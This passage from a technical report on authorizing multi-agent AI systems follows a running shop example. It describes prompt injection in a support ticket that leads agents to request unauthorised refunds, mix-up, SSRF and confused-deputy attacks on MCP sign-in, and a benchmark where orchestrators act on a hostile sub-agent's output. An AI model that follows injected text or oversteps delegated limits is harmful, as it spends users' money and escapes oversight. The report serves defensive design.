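3. It identifies itself to the authorization server and sends the worker's browser there. The request names the ticket tool server in the `resource` parameter and includes a hash of a random secret.
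4. The worker signs in and approves. Her browser returns to the orchestrator with a short-lived code.
5. The orchestrator checks which authorization server the response came from. It then exchanges the code for a token, naming the ticket tool server again and revealing the random secret, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it.
6. The orchestrator sends the token with every request. The ticket tool server must confirm each time that the token is for it, and must neither accept nor forward any other token.

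Clients have to send the `resource` parameter even to authorization servers that do not support it. If the tool server calls another API, it needs a separate token from that API's authorization server.

These rules thoroughly cover which service a token is meant for, but mostly don't address how to verify that whoever presents it is its rightful holder. The specification calls for clients to send ordinary bearer tokens, and its list of underlying standards includes neither DPoP nor certificate-bound tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* relies mainly on secure storage and short token lifetimes to protect against theft.

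A token's permissions can also grow during a task. When a tool server rejects a call for lack of scope, the client asks for the missing scopes and all those it requested before. This saves the worker from approving the same thing twice, but an agent that reads tickets in the morning and posts replies at noon may hold both permissions for the rest of the day.

#### How a client identifies itself

An authorization server needs a way to recognise a client before it asks the worker to approve access. The shop can register its orchestrator in advance, which is the simplest method for its own services. For clients and servers with no earlier relationship, MCP recommends a Client ID Metadata Document, defined in the draft internet standard *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026). The client's identifier is a web address, and the document at that address gives the client's name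 and the return addresses it may use. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that the identifier inside matches the address.

Dynamic Client Registration lets a program register itself at runtime. It still works, but a future version of the protocol will remove it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the official announcement of the July release.

None of this is as strong as a workload certificate. A program on a worker's laptop usually receives the approval at a local address, which any other program on the laptop could also use. A metadata document cannot prevent another program from using that address to impersonate the first. MCP therefore requires the authorization server to show the worker the host name of the return address, and recommends an extra warning if the address is local.

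#### Which authorization server answered

The issuer check defends against a mix-up attack. Suppose the orchestrator also uses an outside tool whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. When the worker signs in for that tool, the attacker's server sends her browser to the shop's sign-in service. She approves, and the shop's service returns a code to the orchestrator. The orchestrator started the sign-in with the attacker's server, so it sends the code to the attacker, who can try to redeem it for a token to the shop's services.

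The client now has to record the chosen authorization server in advance and compare it with the issuer named in the response. In the example, the names differ, so the orchestrator stops before sending the code.

The check has a gap because the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the response. If the name is missing, the client continues unless the recorded server announced that it would send one. Here the recorded server belongs to the attacker and will make no such announcement. The worker is therefore safe only if the shop's sign-in service includes its name. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to require this.

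The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that clients must store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another. Otherwise a malicious tool server could direct a client to a new authorization server and collect the credentials meant for the old one.

#### New openings in the sign-in process

Looking up a tool server's authorization server creates an SSRF risk. A malicious tool server can put the address of the shop's admin API in its metadata, and the orchestrator may send a request to that address before the model has proposed any tool call. *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking private addresses, checking every redirect and sending these requests through a filtering proxy. The shop would need exceptions for its own tool servers on the company network, and should list each server individually.

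A tool server that signs in to another company's API can also let an attacker act as one of its users. Suppose the ticket tool server uses one fixed client identifier at the helpdesk company for all users, but lets any new MCP client register with the tool server. A worker approves access once, and the helpdesk company's sign-in page stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a client with their own return address and sends the worker a link. When she opens it, her browser still has the cookie, so the sign-in page skips the approval step. The attacker receives a code for the ticket tool server, which they can exchange for a token and use to access the helpdesk as that worker.

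The MCP specification calls this a confused deputy. To prevent it, the tool server must ask the worker to approve each client separately before sending the worker to the other company. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that several real MCP servers had sign-in flaws that let an attacker take over an account after one click. Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed them by late September. The November 2025 MCP revision added guidance on the risks.

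The July 2026 revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A tool server that needs to keep state between calls, such as a draft reply, now gives the model a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The announcement presents this as an advantage because the model can see the handle and use it across tools. But text in a ticket can influence which handle the model sends, and a reply could accidentally reveal one. So tool servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. MCP recommends storing each handle under the user identity from the verified token, so that one user's handle does not work for another.

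#### Optional authorization and local servers

Authorization is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only to tool servers that support it. A server on the company network without authorization accepts any caller, just as the admin API does.

Local servers follow different rules. The orchestrator starts a local server on its own machine and communicates with it through standard input and output, so no other machine can connect. Under the specification, as in the June revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), these servers should take their credentials, usually a stored key, from the environment instead of using OAuth. A local server also runs with the same privileges as the program that started it, so MCP recommends that developers sandbox it.

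### How many servers follow the rules

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found that many live servers require no authentication, though some of these may be public services with nothing to protect. It also found authentication flaws, many of which could leak private information or let an attacker take over accounts. The researchers obtained nine CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities.

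*MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), by the internet-monitoring company Censys, counted 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026. Of these, 687 offered control over a system, including running commands. Censys also reports that 89.4% used the March 2025 version of the protocol, which would mean that most had not adopted the June 2025 ban on token passthrough. But this figure may partly reflect which version the scanner proposed, because under the older versions a server agreed to its client's proposed version if it supported it.

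Neither source reports what share of servers reject a token meant for another service, which is the most important figure here. The shop can still test its own services by sending billing a valid helpdesk token and checking whether billing rejects it.

### Agyn, a platform with an identity for each agent

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's open-source platform for running agents. The platform combines workload identity with the separation of secrets that a credential broker provides.

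When a user starts a conversation, Agyn starts a separate instance of the agent for that user and task, with its own certificate. The instance connects to the platform's services through mutual TLS. A gateway reads the identity from the connection and passes it along so that every later service can identify the calling agent. Policies block any connection not explicitly permitted. By default, Agyn stops an instance after five idle minutes and deletes its identity. The files and conversation remain, and the next message starts a new instance that continues where the old one stopped.

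Inside an instance, the agent and each tool server run in their own containers, with separate files and processes. Agyn places a secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool server's. On such a platform, the helpdesk token for ticket 4711 would be in the ticket tool server's container, where code that the agent runs could not read it.

Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They do not test this with attacks, and their evaluation is a table comparing Agyn's features with those of four other platforms. The design also leaves one connection between the containers, the loopback interface. A compromised tool server could not read another server's files, but it might be able to send that server requests over the interface if it accepts any local caller. Such requests compromised TicketOracle's admin API. Strict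 enforcement of spending limits is also unfinished, and METR's $600,000 loss shows why a platform should have them.

If each instance serves one user and one task, its identity is more informative than a shared service account's, because billing could trace a refund to a particular worker's conversation.

### Why a verified identity does not settle authority

Suppose text in ticket 4711 leads the refund sub-agent to request a £500 refund. The sub-agent's certificate is genuine, the token belongs to it, and the token's audience is the billing service. The request passes every check in this section except the refund limit, and it can pass that too if the token permits all refunds.

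Identity can also mislead an orchestrator when it chooses which sub-agent to rely on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator directs four sub-agents. One sub-agent has a risky goal, such as carrying out an attack hidden in a web page, and the other three work for the user. In most tasks the orchestrator sees a label for each sub-agent, such as whether its model is from the same family as the orchestrator's, and the label may be false. The researchers tested 16 systems built from eight language models and three agent programs (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi).

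When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0% across systems. These figures cover only runs in which a sub-agent contradicted the risky one, so they don't measure how often the agents did harm. Kimi K2.6 acted on the risky response in every contradicted case, yet its harm score was among the lowest. In the OpenCode systems, the orchestrator received no evidence against any response in 73.2% of tasks when it could choose how many sub-agents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

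False labels appeared to have a large effect. The orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family label was truthful and in 74.6% when it was reversed. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the group of models behind them also changed in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe in detail.

Authentication can stop a sub-agent from displaying a false label, but it doesn't help when a correctly labelled sub-agent is following a hostile document. Mao and colleagues tested three defences with a single orchestrator model, MiniMax M3. They hid the labels, proved to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine, or forced a check before any action. The table gives the score for harm at the end of the task, where higher is worse.

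| Agent program | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm rose in all three programs when the labels came with proof. Mao and colleagues say this happened because the proof made the risky sub-agent's label more credible. That is plausible for OpenCode, where the harm score rose by 6.5 points, but the 0.2-point rise in OpenClaw is too small to mean anything. The explanation also doesn't cover the slight rise in harm in OpenCode and Pi when the labels were hidden. Hiding the labels gave better results on the benchmark's other measures and improved 20 of 24 results overall.

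The finding comes from one model and may not hold generally, but it suggests a sensible division for the shop. Billing needs the sub-agent's verified identity to decide whether to accept a connection. The orchestrator's model does not need to see the label "verified", because it does not show whether a £500 refund is right.

The risk also spread less often when the orchestrator corrected course early. Among OpenCode tasks where all four sub-agents replied and contradicting evidence arrived, it spread in 13.4% of those where the orchestrator changed course before the first action and 56.5% of those where it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

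Forcing the orchestrator to check first helped only when it had something to check against. The forced check improved six of eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but worsened six in OpenClaw, where a safer response was visible in only 20.0% of tasks. Similarly, when the refund sub-agent asks for £500, billing can verify the sub-agent's identity, but it can refuse the refund only if it also has the sub-agent's limit.

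## Passing a user's authority through several agents and services

The worker's request passes through the orchestrator and the refund sub-agent before it reaches the billing service. Either agent can omit her £50 limit or use broader authority of its own. To refuse a £500 refund on ticket 4711, the billing service therefore needs her limit in a form that neither agent can raise.

### The intersection rule

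The authority behind a call at the end of a chain should be the intersection of what the user, the operator, each agent and the task allow. The service should carry out an operation only if it belongs to every one of these sets:

> user's rights ∩ operator's policy ∩ first agent's permissions ∩ … ∩ last agent's permissions ∩ task

With made-up limits, the sets for ticket 4711 might look like this:

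| Source of the limit | Refunds it allows |
|---|---|
| Worker's own rights | Any order, up to £200 |
| Shop's policy for agents | Any order, up to £100 |
| Orchestrator | Orders with an open ticket, any amount |
| Refund sub-agent | Any order, any amount |
| Task | One refund on order A-20931, up to £50 |
| **Intersection** | One refund on order A-20931, up to £50 |

The sub-agent's broad permission does no harm here, because the other sets limit it. If the worker were a trainee with no right to issue refunds, the intersection would be empty, whatever the agents were permitted to do. A system that narrows authority at every hop follows the rule automatically, as long as the first grant lies within the user's rights, the operator's policy and the task.

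### How a read-only request ends in a refund

A shared service account breaks the rule, because the service at the end sees only what the account may do. Suppose the worker asks the agent just to summarise ticket 4711, so the task allows reading one ticket and nothing else. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar failure through an inbox of invoices. In the shop it would go like this:

1. The orchestrator reads the ticket, and text in the complaint asks for a refund.
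2. The orchestrator's model asks the refund sub-agent to pay £50. Its message leaves out that the worker wanted only a summary.
3. The sub-agent calls billing with an account that the shop set up for all its support staff.
4. Billing recognises the account, which may refund any order, and pays.

Billing applied only the sub-agent's limit, one of the five in the table. It could not apply the other four because it never received the worker's identity or the task. Surapani and colleagues call it authority drift when the permission in use at the end of the chain is broader, or harder to trace, than the one the user granted.

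### Impersonation and delegation

The shop could instead have the sub-agent call billing in the worker's name. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, describes two ways to do this. With impersonation, the token identifies only the worker, so billing cannot tell the sub-agent from her. With delegation, the token identifies the worker and names the sub-agent as the party acting for her.

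Impersonation works with existing services, and the authorization server can limit the token's scope or lifetime, or restrict it to a single use. But billing's log would show that the worker issued the refund herself. Billing also couldn't limit agents' refunds to £100 while allowing staff £200, since the token wouldn't identify the caller as an agent.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, argues that plain OAuth leads developers to the worse options because it assumes one delegation, from a user through one client to one server. Developers who use it for a longer chain tend either to replay the user's token, which is impersonation, or to fall back on broad API keys.

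### Token exchange, hop by hop

In a token exchange, a program sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for another. The subject token represents the person the program is acting for, and the actor token represents the program that will act. The program also specifies the audience and scope it wants for the new token.

Suppose the worker has signed in, and the orchestrator holds a token that lets it reply to tickets, read customer records and issue refunds for her. Two exchanges then lead to billing:

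| Part of the request | First exchange, by the orchestrator | Second exchange, by the refund sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject token | The worker's token | The token from the first exchange |
| Actor token | The orchestrator's own | The sub-agent's own |
| Audience | Refund sub-agent | Billing |
| Scope | Issue refunds | Issue refunds |

Each time, the authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether to issue a new one. It should also authenticate the program making the request. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who stole one token could trade it for others. The worker's token can include a "may_act" claim, which names the party that may act for her.

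A program should ask for access to one service at a time. The standard treats a request for several scopes and several services as a request for every scope at every service. Two scopes and three services therefore make six combinations, some of which the program probably doesn't need.

After the second exchange, the token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.shop.example",
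  "aud": "https://billing.shop.example",
  "sub": "worker-27",
  "scope": "refunds:issue",
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" claim identifies the worker. The outer "act" claim names the current actor, and the "act" claim nested inside it names the previous one. A longer chain would have more nested "act" claims, with the earliest actor in the innermost.

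#### What billing can conclude

A valid signature confirms to billing that the shop's sign-in service issued this token for billing and that the refund sub-agent is acting for worker 27. Billing can then check whether she may issue refunds and apply the shop's £100 limit for agents. The token also contains the sign-in service's record that the orchestrator acted earlier.

Under the standard, billing may use only the top-level claims and the current actor to decide whether to pay. The earlier actors in that record are informational. To block refunds that began with a particular agent, the shop's sign-in service would have to act during the exchange. The orchestrator has signed nothing in this token, so billing relies on the sign-in service's account of what happened.

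The claims don't show that the worker asked for a refund. The token would look the same if she had asked for a summary and the orchestrator had requested the refund scope anyway. It also contains no order number or amount, so only billing's existing limits could stop a £500 refund. To pass on the £50 limit, the shop could add a structured entry, as Rich Authorization Requests allow. Its sign-in service would then have to preserve or narrow the entry at every exchange, because RFC 8693 leaves that to local policy.

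Nested "act" claims can record the delegation chain, so Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, goes too far in writing that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. But the record is optional, and a developer can't count on finding one. A request without an actor token produces an impersonation token, and whether a chain is recorded depends on the authorization server. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across different types of token.

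### Macaroons, which the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can restrict without contacting another service. The holder adds a caveat, a condition that a request must meet, and passes on the narrower token.

A macaroon relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a message. Someone without the key can't compute that value. In a macaroon, the value for each message becomes the key for the next.

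A toy version of the chain computes the value by squaring the key, adding a number that stands for the message, and keeping the last two digits. Billing's secret root key is 37.

| Message | Added by | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier (12) | Billing | 37² + 12 = 1381 | 81 |
| Refund at most £50 (50) | Billing | 81² + 50 = 6611 | 11 |
| Only order A-20931 (31) | Orchestrator | 11² + 31 = 152 | 52 |

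Billing gives the orchestrator the identifier, the £50 caveat and the value 11. The orchestrator adds the order caveat, using 11 as the key to compute a new value, 52. It sends the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and 52. It leaves out 11 because a macaroon contains only the last value in the chain, which serves as its signature.

When the sub-agent asks for a £30 refund, billing verifies the macaroon:

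1. It uses the identifier to find the root key, 37.
2. It repeats the three calculations and gets 52, which matches the signature.
3. It checks each caveat against the request. £30 is below £50, and the order number is right. A caveat that billing doesn't understand counts as a failure.

Now suppose text in the ticket leads the sub-agent to delete the order caveat so that it can refund a different order. Billing repeats the calculation for the remaining messages and gets 11, but the macaroon still has 52, so billing refuses. The sub-agent would need to supply 11, which it has never seen. It could guess a two-digit value by trying all 100 possibilities. A real macaroon uses HMAC, a standard MAC function, with values of perhaps 128 bits. That gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and there is no known practical way to work backwards.

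A caveat restricts only the agents further down the chain. The orchestrator still has the value 11, so its own caveat doesn't bind it. It can also name the wrong order if the complaint misleads its model before it adds the order number. Neither agent can remove the £50 caveat, because billing added it first. Important limits therefore have to be added before any model reads the ticket.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. The orchestrator could add one requiring the shop's sign-in service to confirm that the worker is still logged in. The sub-agent would then have to fetch a second macaroon from the sign-in service, valid for perhaps a few seconds, and send both to billing. Billing wouldn't need to know who the worker is. The sub-agent's software must tie the second macaroon to the first, or a dishonest service that received the second could reuse it elsewhere.

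Verification took about 0.1 milliseconds in Birgisson and colleagues' Python prototype. In exchange for this speed, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification needs the root key, and anyone with that key can rewrite the caveats. Each service therefore needs its own macaroons. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so a thief could use the sub-agent's copy for a refund on that order.

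### Invocation-bound tokens

The Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash proposes, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each party signs its own part of the token with a private key, and any service that has the public keys can verify the whole chain. Prakash calls these invocation-bound capability tokens. A simple signed format covers a single hop, and longer chains use a format in which each agent appends a block:

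| Block | Signed by | Possible content for ticket 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The worker's system | Refunds up to £50, at most three delegations, valid for 30 minutes |
| Delegation | Orchestrator | Refund sub-agent may issue a refund; reason: damaged parcel, ticket 4711 |
| Completion (optional) | Refund sub-agent | £30 refunded, with a fingerprint of the result |

Billing checks every signature and refuses the token if a block grants more than the one before it. The orchestrator signs its own delegation, which gives an investigator better evidence than a nested "act" claim. But a misled orchestrator can sign a false reason, since billing only has to check that the reason isn't empty, and the completion block is the sub-agent's own report of what it did.

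The protocol's standard templates cover the tool, the budget, the number of delegations and the time. Restricting a token to one order would need an extra rule. The budget sets a ceiling for the token but doesn't keep a running total, so billing has to count refunds itself to stop a second one of £50.

#### Measured cost

Prakash's measurements suggest that such tokens add little delay. Checking a single-hop token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond in both languages. In ten runs with two agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, delegating and verifying tokens took 2.35 of an average 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Everything ran on one laptop-class machine, so the tests didn't measure how the protocol performs over a real network. Prakash didn't compare the protocol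 with OAuth.

The security test is less informative. The protocol rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds of forbidden request, each repeated 100 times against fixed rules. Ordinary signed tokens allowed two of the six kinds, delegating too many times and giving no reason, because they have no rules about either. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that the protocol enforces its own rules. Prakash did not set out to prevent an agent from misusing a permission it holds.

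### Choosing between them

Each approach has a good case on every point that a shop would care about.

| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Invocation-bound tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | The authorization server can refuse any hop | The issuing service sets the outer limits | The first signer fixes the scope, expiry and number of hops |
| Revocation | The server can refuse the next exchange | Deleting a root key disables every macaroon made from it | Tokens last under an hour, so few need revoking |
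| Offline use | A service can check a signed token by itself | A holder can narrow a macaroon by itself | Holders can narrow tokens, and any service with the keys can check them |
| Privacy | The token can contain a pseudonym for the worker | The service need not learn who the worker is | No central server has to see each delegation |
| Adoption | Published standard, extends OAuth | Fast, simple code that one service can adopt alone | Open-source code with support for MCP |

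Token exchange is the natural choice for the shop because it runs its own sign-in service and billing already accepts that service's tokens. The exchange adds two requests per refund, a small delay compared with the seconds a model takes. The drawbacks are that every hop is visible to the sign-in service and that new refunds stop if the service fails. Tokens that holders can narrow themselves make more sense when an agent creates many short-lived sub-agents or can't always reach the sign-in service.

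The approaches can also be combined. Birgisson and colleagues suggest issuing OAuth tokens as macaroons, and Madden (2024) describes a version that can use the ordinary OAuth fields for scope, audience and expiry as caveats. He says the main reasons to hesitate are that macaroons have no standard and that few people like the library everyone uses instead. Invocation-bound tokens have an even weaker record, and Prakash reports no production use of them.

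### South and colleagues' proposal

All of these tokens need somebody to state the limits at the start, and a way to connect them to a real person. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to do both with OpenID Connect, the widely used extension of OAuth for signing people in. Their design has three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** identifies the worker, as in an ordinary sign-in.
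- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can't do, for example that it can't process video.
- **The delegation token** authorizes this agent to act for this worker. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens and states the limits and the expiry.

The worker signs in with her identity provider, registers the agent there and issues the delegation token. A service that trusts the provider can then confirm who delegated what to which agent. South and colleagues also note that the law can hold a company responsible for what its representative reasonably appeared to have authority to do. They argue that a delegation others can verify makes it clearer what authority the company actually gave.

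The worker first writes the limits in ordinary language, such as "Refund up to £50 on the order in ticket 4711." A language model turns this into a structured rule, which she reviews and corrects before it takes effect. South and colleagues want these rules to cover mainly resources, such as records, files and APIs, because ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources. They treat open-ended descriptions of the task as guidance.

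The method extends to a second agent. In the paper's example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. In the shop, the worker should approve it, because the orchestrator's approval adds no protection if its model has read a hostile ticket.

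South and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The worker may have to sign in separately for each service. The identity provider can see which services her agents use and build a profile of her activity. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that a holder can present without going back to the provider, would reveal less but lack OpenID Connect's mature software. The translation from language to rules can also introduce errors, which a tired reviewer may miss. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often these errors occur or how often reviewers miss them.

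### Authority that outlives its task

A token can remain valid after the reason for issuing it no longer applies. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth. They propose that the service check whether the task is still open, how many calls the agent has made, and when someone last checked the agent's authority. If each check sends the user another prompt, though, the user may stop reading the prompts.

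Each exchange in a chain can extend access further past the original token's expiry, because an exchange under RFC 8693 doesn't link the new token to the old one. Suppose each token lasts five minutes and the worker's expires at 10:05. If the orchestrator exchanges it at 10:04, the new token may last until 10:09, and if the sub-agent exchanges that one at 10:08, the billing token may last until 10:13. The authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the old one.

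Revocation has the same gap. If the worker cancels the task at 10:02, the server can revoke her token. But the sub-agent holds a different token, which keeps working unless the server has recorded that it was derived from hers. Even then, billing has to check with the server whether the token has been revoked, because its signature and expiry are still valid.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification, requires this kind of record and issues a single-use token for each approved action. Revoking one agent's token invalidates every token that descends from it. Macaroons get a similar result more simply, because deleting the root key invalidates every chain that began with it. Billing would have to use a separate root key for each task, or cancelling one refund would cancel the others. The first version of Prakash's protocol relies on tokens that last under an hour, which is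 a long time for an agent that needs seconds to issue a refund. His software has no working revocation check.

#### Across organisations

None of this applies to the helpdesk company. If the shop dismisses the worker at noon, its sign-in service stops issuing tokens in her name, but the helpdesk company issued its own token to the orchestrator that morning and may not learn that she has left. ConnectWise faced the same limit with its customers' systems.

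Surapani and colleagues list revocation between organisations as an open problem, along with several related ones. One company has to translate its limits into another's scopes. The two companies also have to agree on how much of the chain of agents to reveal, because the helpdesk company has little need to know how the shop organises its agents. If the chain causes harm, they need evidence that both accept.

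A macaroon could require fresh proof from the shop for every helpdesk call, which would make revocation almost immediate. But the helpdesk company would have to support macaroons, and an outage at the shop's sign-in service would stop staff from answering tickets. It is more realistic for most shops to ask for short-lived tokens and keep a list of outside services where somebody has to remove a departing worker's access by hand.

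### Where standardisation stands

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but much of the work specific to agents was still in draft in spring 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, lets anyone submit a draft, so a draft's existence says little about its chances. Prakash reviewed several of them in March:

| Draft | What it would add | What Prakash finds missing |
|---|---|---|
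| AI agent authentication and authorization | A model that combines workload identity with OAuth | A finished security section |
| WIMSE for AI agents | A credential that ties an agent to its owner | Chains of more than two parties |
| Agentic JWT | Agent details in a signed token | A way for the holder to narrow it |
| Agent Authorization Profile | OAuth claims for the task and the delegation chain | Delegation without a server in each domain |
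| Transaction Tokens for Agents | The user and the acting agent, recorded through a series of internal calls | Narrowing, and use between organisations |

Prakash is promoting a rival protocol and judges the drafts by its properties. Some of the gaps are deliberate. For example, transaction tokens are meant for services within one organisation. They would suit the path from the shop's orchestrator to billing, where the worker's identity gets lost today, although the shop would still have to add the £50 limit.

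Cross-application access, which Okta promotes and which has an IETF draft, covers access across company boundaries. The shop's sign-in service would give the orchestrator a signed statement about the worker, addressed to the helpdesk company's authorization server, which would issue its own token in return. The shop could stop new access from one place, but a token the helpdesk company had already issued would last until it expired or that company revoked it.

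The proposals also differ on how a service should treat a delegation chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires systems to validate the entire chain and reduce the scope at every step. RFC 8693 tells services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. McGuinness's draft is meant to make the "act" claim consistent across token types, but it was a first version by one person, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless he renewed it.

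The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on identity for software and AI agents. According to *AI Identity*, the project identifies the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies. Without a shared format, the shop and the helpdesk company could both use token exchange correctly and still be unable to read each other's chains.

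## Checking each tool call outside the model

The worker's £50 limit protects the shop only if some program compares it with each proposed refund before billing pays. Security engineers call the place where this happens a policy enforcement point. It checks a call against a policy and can block the call before it takes effect. The shop could put one in any of several parts of its system, and the position determines what information the check can use and which calls can bypass it.

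### Why a system prompt is not an enforcement point

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that the orchestrator sends to the model before the conversation. It is sensible to include a rule such as "never refund more than £50", and the model will usually comply. But the model reads that rule together with the text of ticket 4711, and if it follows the ticket instead, nothing stops the call. TicketOracle's prompt-based list of permitted addresses failed this way.

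Surapani and colleagues give three reasons why even a well-trained model can't be the only check. Its compliance is probabilistic, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it produces no record of a policy decision. They still value training models to propose fewer forbidden calls, as a first filter before the checks outside the model.

They also describe three common measures that don't check each call. Some systems ask the user to approve a broad tool or account before the work begins, when nobody knows which calls the agent will make. Others offer fewer tools but leave each remaining tool as powerful as before. A third group only logs calls afterwards, which helps investigators but can't reverse an action such as a payment.

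### Six places for the check

Suppose text in the ticket leads the agent to request a £500 refund on order A-20877, which belongs to another customer. The table follows Surapani and colleagues' comparison of six placements for a check. Its last column gives the result if the shop had only the check in that row.

| Placement | What it can check | Main weakness | The £500 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
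| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another route | Refused, if the sub-agent's calls also pass through it |
| In the orchestrator | The task, earlier steps, requests to sub-agents | Tied to one agent framework | Refused, because the worker's task concerns another order |
| Around the tool | Arguments of each call | No information about earlier steps | Refused if above a fixed ceiling, but £40 on the wrong order would pass |
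| At the tool server or gateway | Service, operation, contents of the token | May have no information about the task | Refused only if the token contains the order or the limit |
| In the sandbox or network | Files, programs, connections | Can't interpret a refund | Allowed, because the sub-agent may connect to billing |
| In the billing service | Operation, order, credential | Often receives only the last credential | Refused only if the limit reaches billing, or a rule of its own applies |

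A check near the model has the most information about the task but is the least able to stop a call. When a shop worker requests a refund, the orchestrator can compare the agent's refund call with that request, but an attacker who steals the sub-agent's token can call the billing service without going through the orchestrator. The billing service can refuse that call whatever route it took, but it doesn't have the information about which order the worker meant unless another component passes it on. The shop therefore needs at least one check near the model and at least one at the billing service.

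Adding more layers creates more work and more room for error. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that somebody has to write a complete policy, and that an error in it can create a vulnerability or stop legitimate work. If the shop wrote the refund limit separately in six places, the copies would soon differ. It's safer to set the limit once and have each layer read it from there.

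Commercial platforms already provide part of this. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, Amazon's permission system checks the action and the resource for every call. But Surapani and colleagues note that the permissions belong to the agent's role, and nothing represents the person the agent is working for. The system could confirm that the shop's agent may issue refunds, but it could not check the £50 limit this worker had set.

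### A refused refund, step by step

The orchestrator's policy for ticket 4711 could be as short as this:

```text
Task: ticket 4711, for worker 27

allow   read a ticket     if the ticket is 4711
allow   read an order     if the order is A-20931
allow   post a reply      if the ticket is 4711
allow   issue a refund    if the order is A-20931
                          and the amount is at most £50
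                          and this task has no earlier refund
refuse  everything else
```

The request for £500 then goes through the system like this:

1. Ordinary software fills in the policy from the worker's request and the order linked to the ticket, before any model reads the complaint.
2. The model asks to read ticket 4711. The orchestrator allows this and marks the returned text as written by an outsider.
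3. The model asks the refund sub-agent to pay £500 on order A-20877. The order and the amount both break the policy, so the orchestrator refuses, and the request never reaches the sub-agent.
4. The orchestrator returns an error to the model, which can still answer the ticket or propose a refund within the limit. It also logs the proposed call, the rule that applied and the source of the arguments.

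Now suppose an attacker compromises the sub-agent and bypasses the orchestrator. The check around the refund tool blocks the £500 refund because it exceeds the shop's £100 ceiling for agents. If the attacker bypasses that check too, the network lets the request through, since the sub-agent is supposed to connect to billing. Billing then checks the request against the order and limit in the token and rejects it.

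A program can make each of these refusals without recognising the complaint as hostile. Surapani and colleagues make the same point with a calendar assistant that is summarising a week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary to an outside address. The policy blocks both the salary lookup and the email because the task covers only reading the calendar.

### Outgoing connections and internal callers

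The network can't judge a refund, but it's the best place to stop the web-fetch tool from reaching the admin API. Egress rules limit the outgoing connections that a program may make. The shop would need only a few:

| Program | Where it may connect |
|---|---|
| Ticket tool server | The helpdesk API |
| Refund sub-agent's tool | Billing |
| Web-fetch tool | A filtering proxy that reaches couriers' public websites |
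| Code that the agent writes and runs | Nowhere |

*Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends putting tool servers in their own network segments, with strict filtering of inbound and outbound traffic. It also recommends mutual TLS between services, so that access depends on a program's identity as well as its network location.

The web-fetch tool should also have an allow-list in its own code, where neither the model nor a web page can change it. The tool can check the full address, while a network egress rule often covers only the machine and port. But the egress rule still works when the tool has a bug. For example, it could have stopped attackers from using the mcp-atlassian flaw to reach the cloud metadata endpoint.

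Neither list helps if data can leak through a permitted destination. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that allows email, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The shop has the same problem with the helpdesk, because the agent has to post replies there and the ticket's author can read them.

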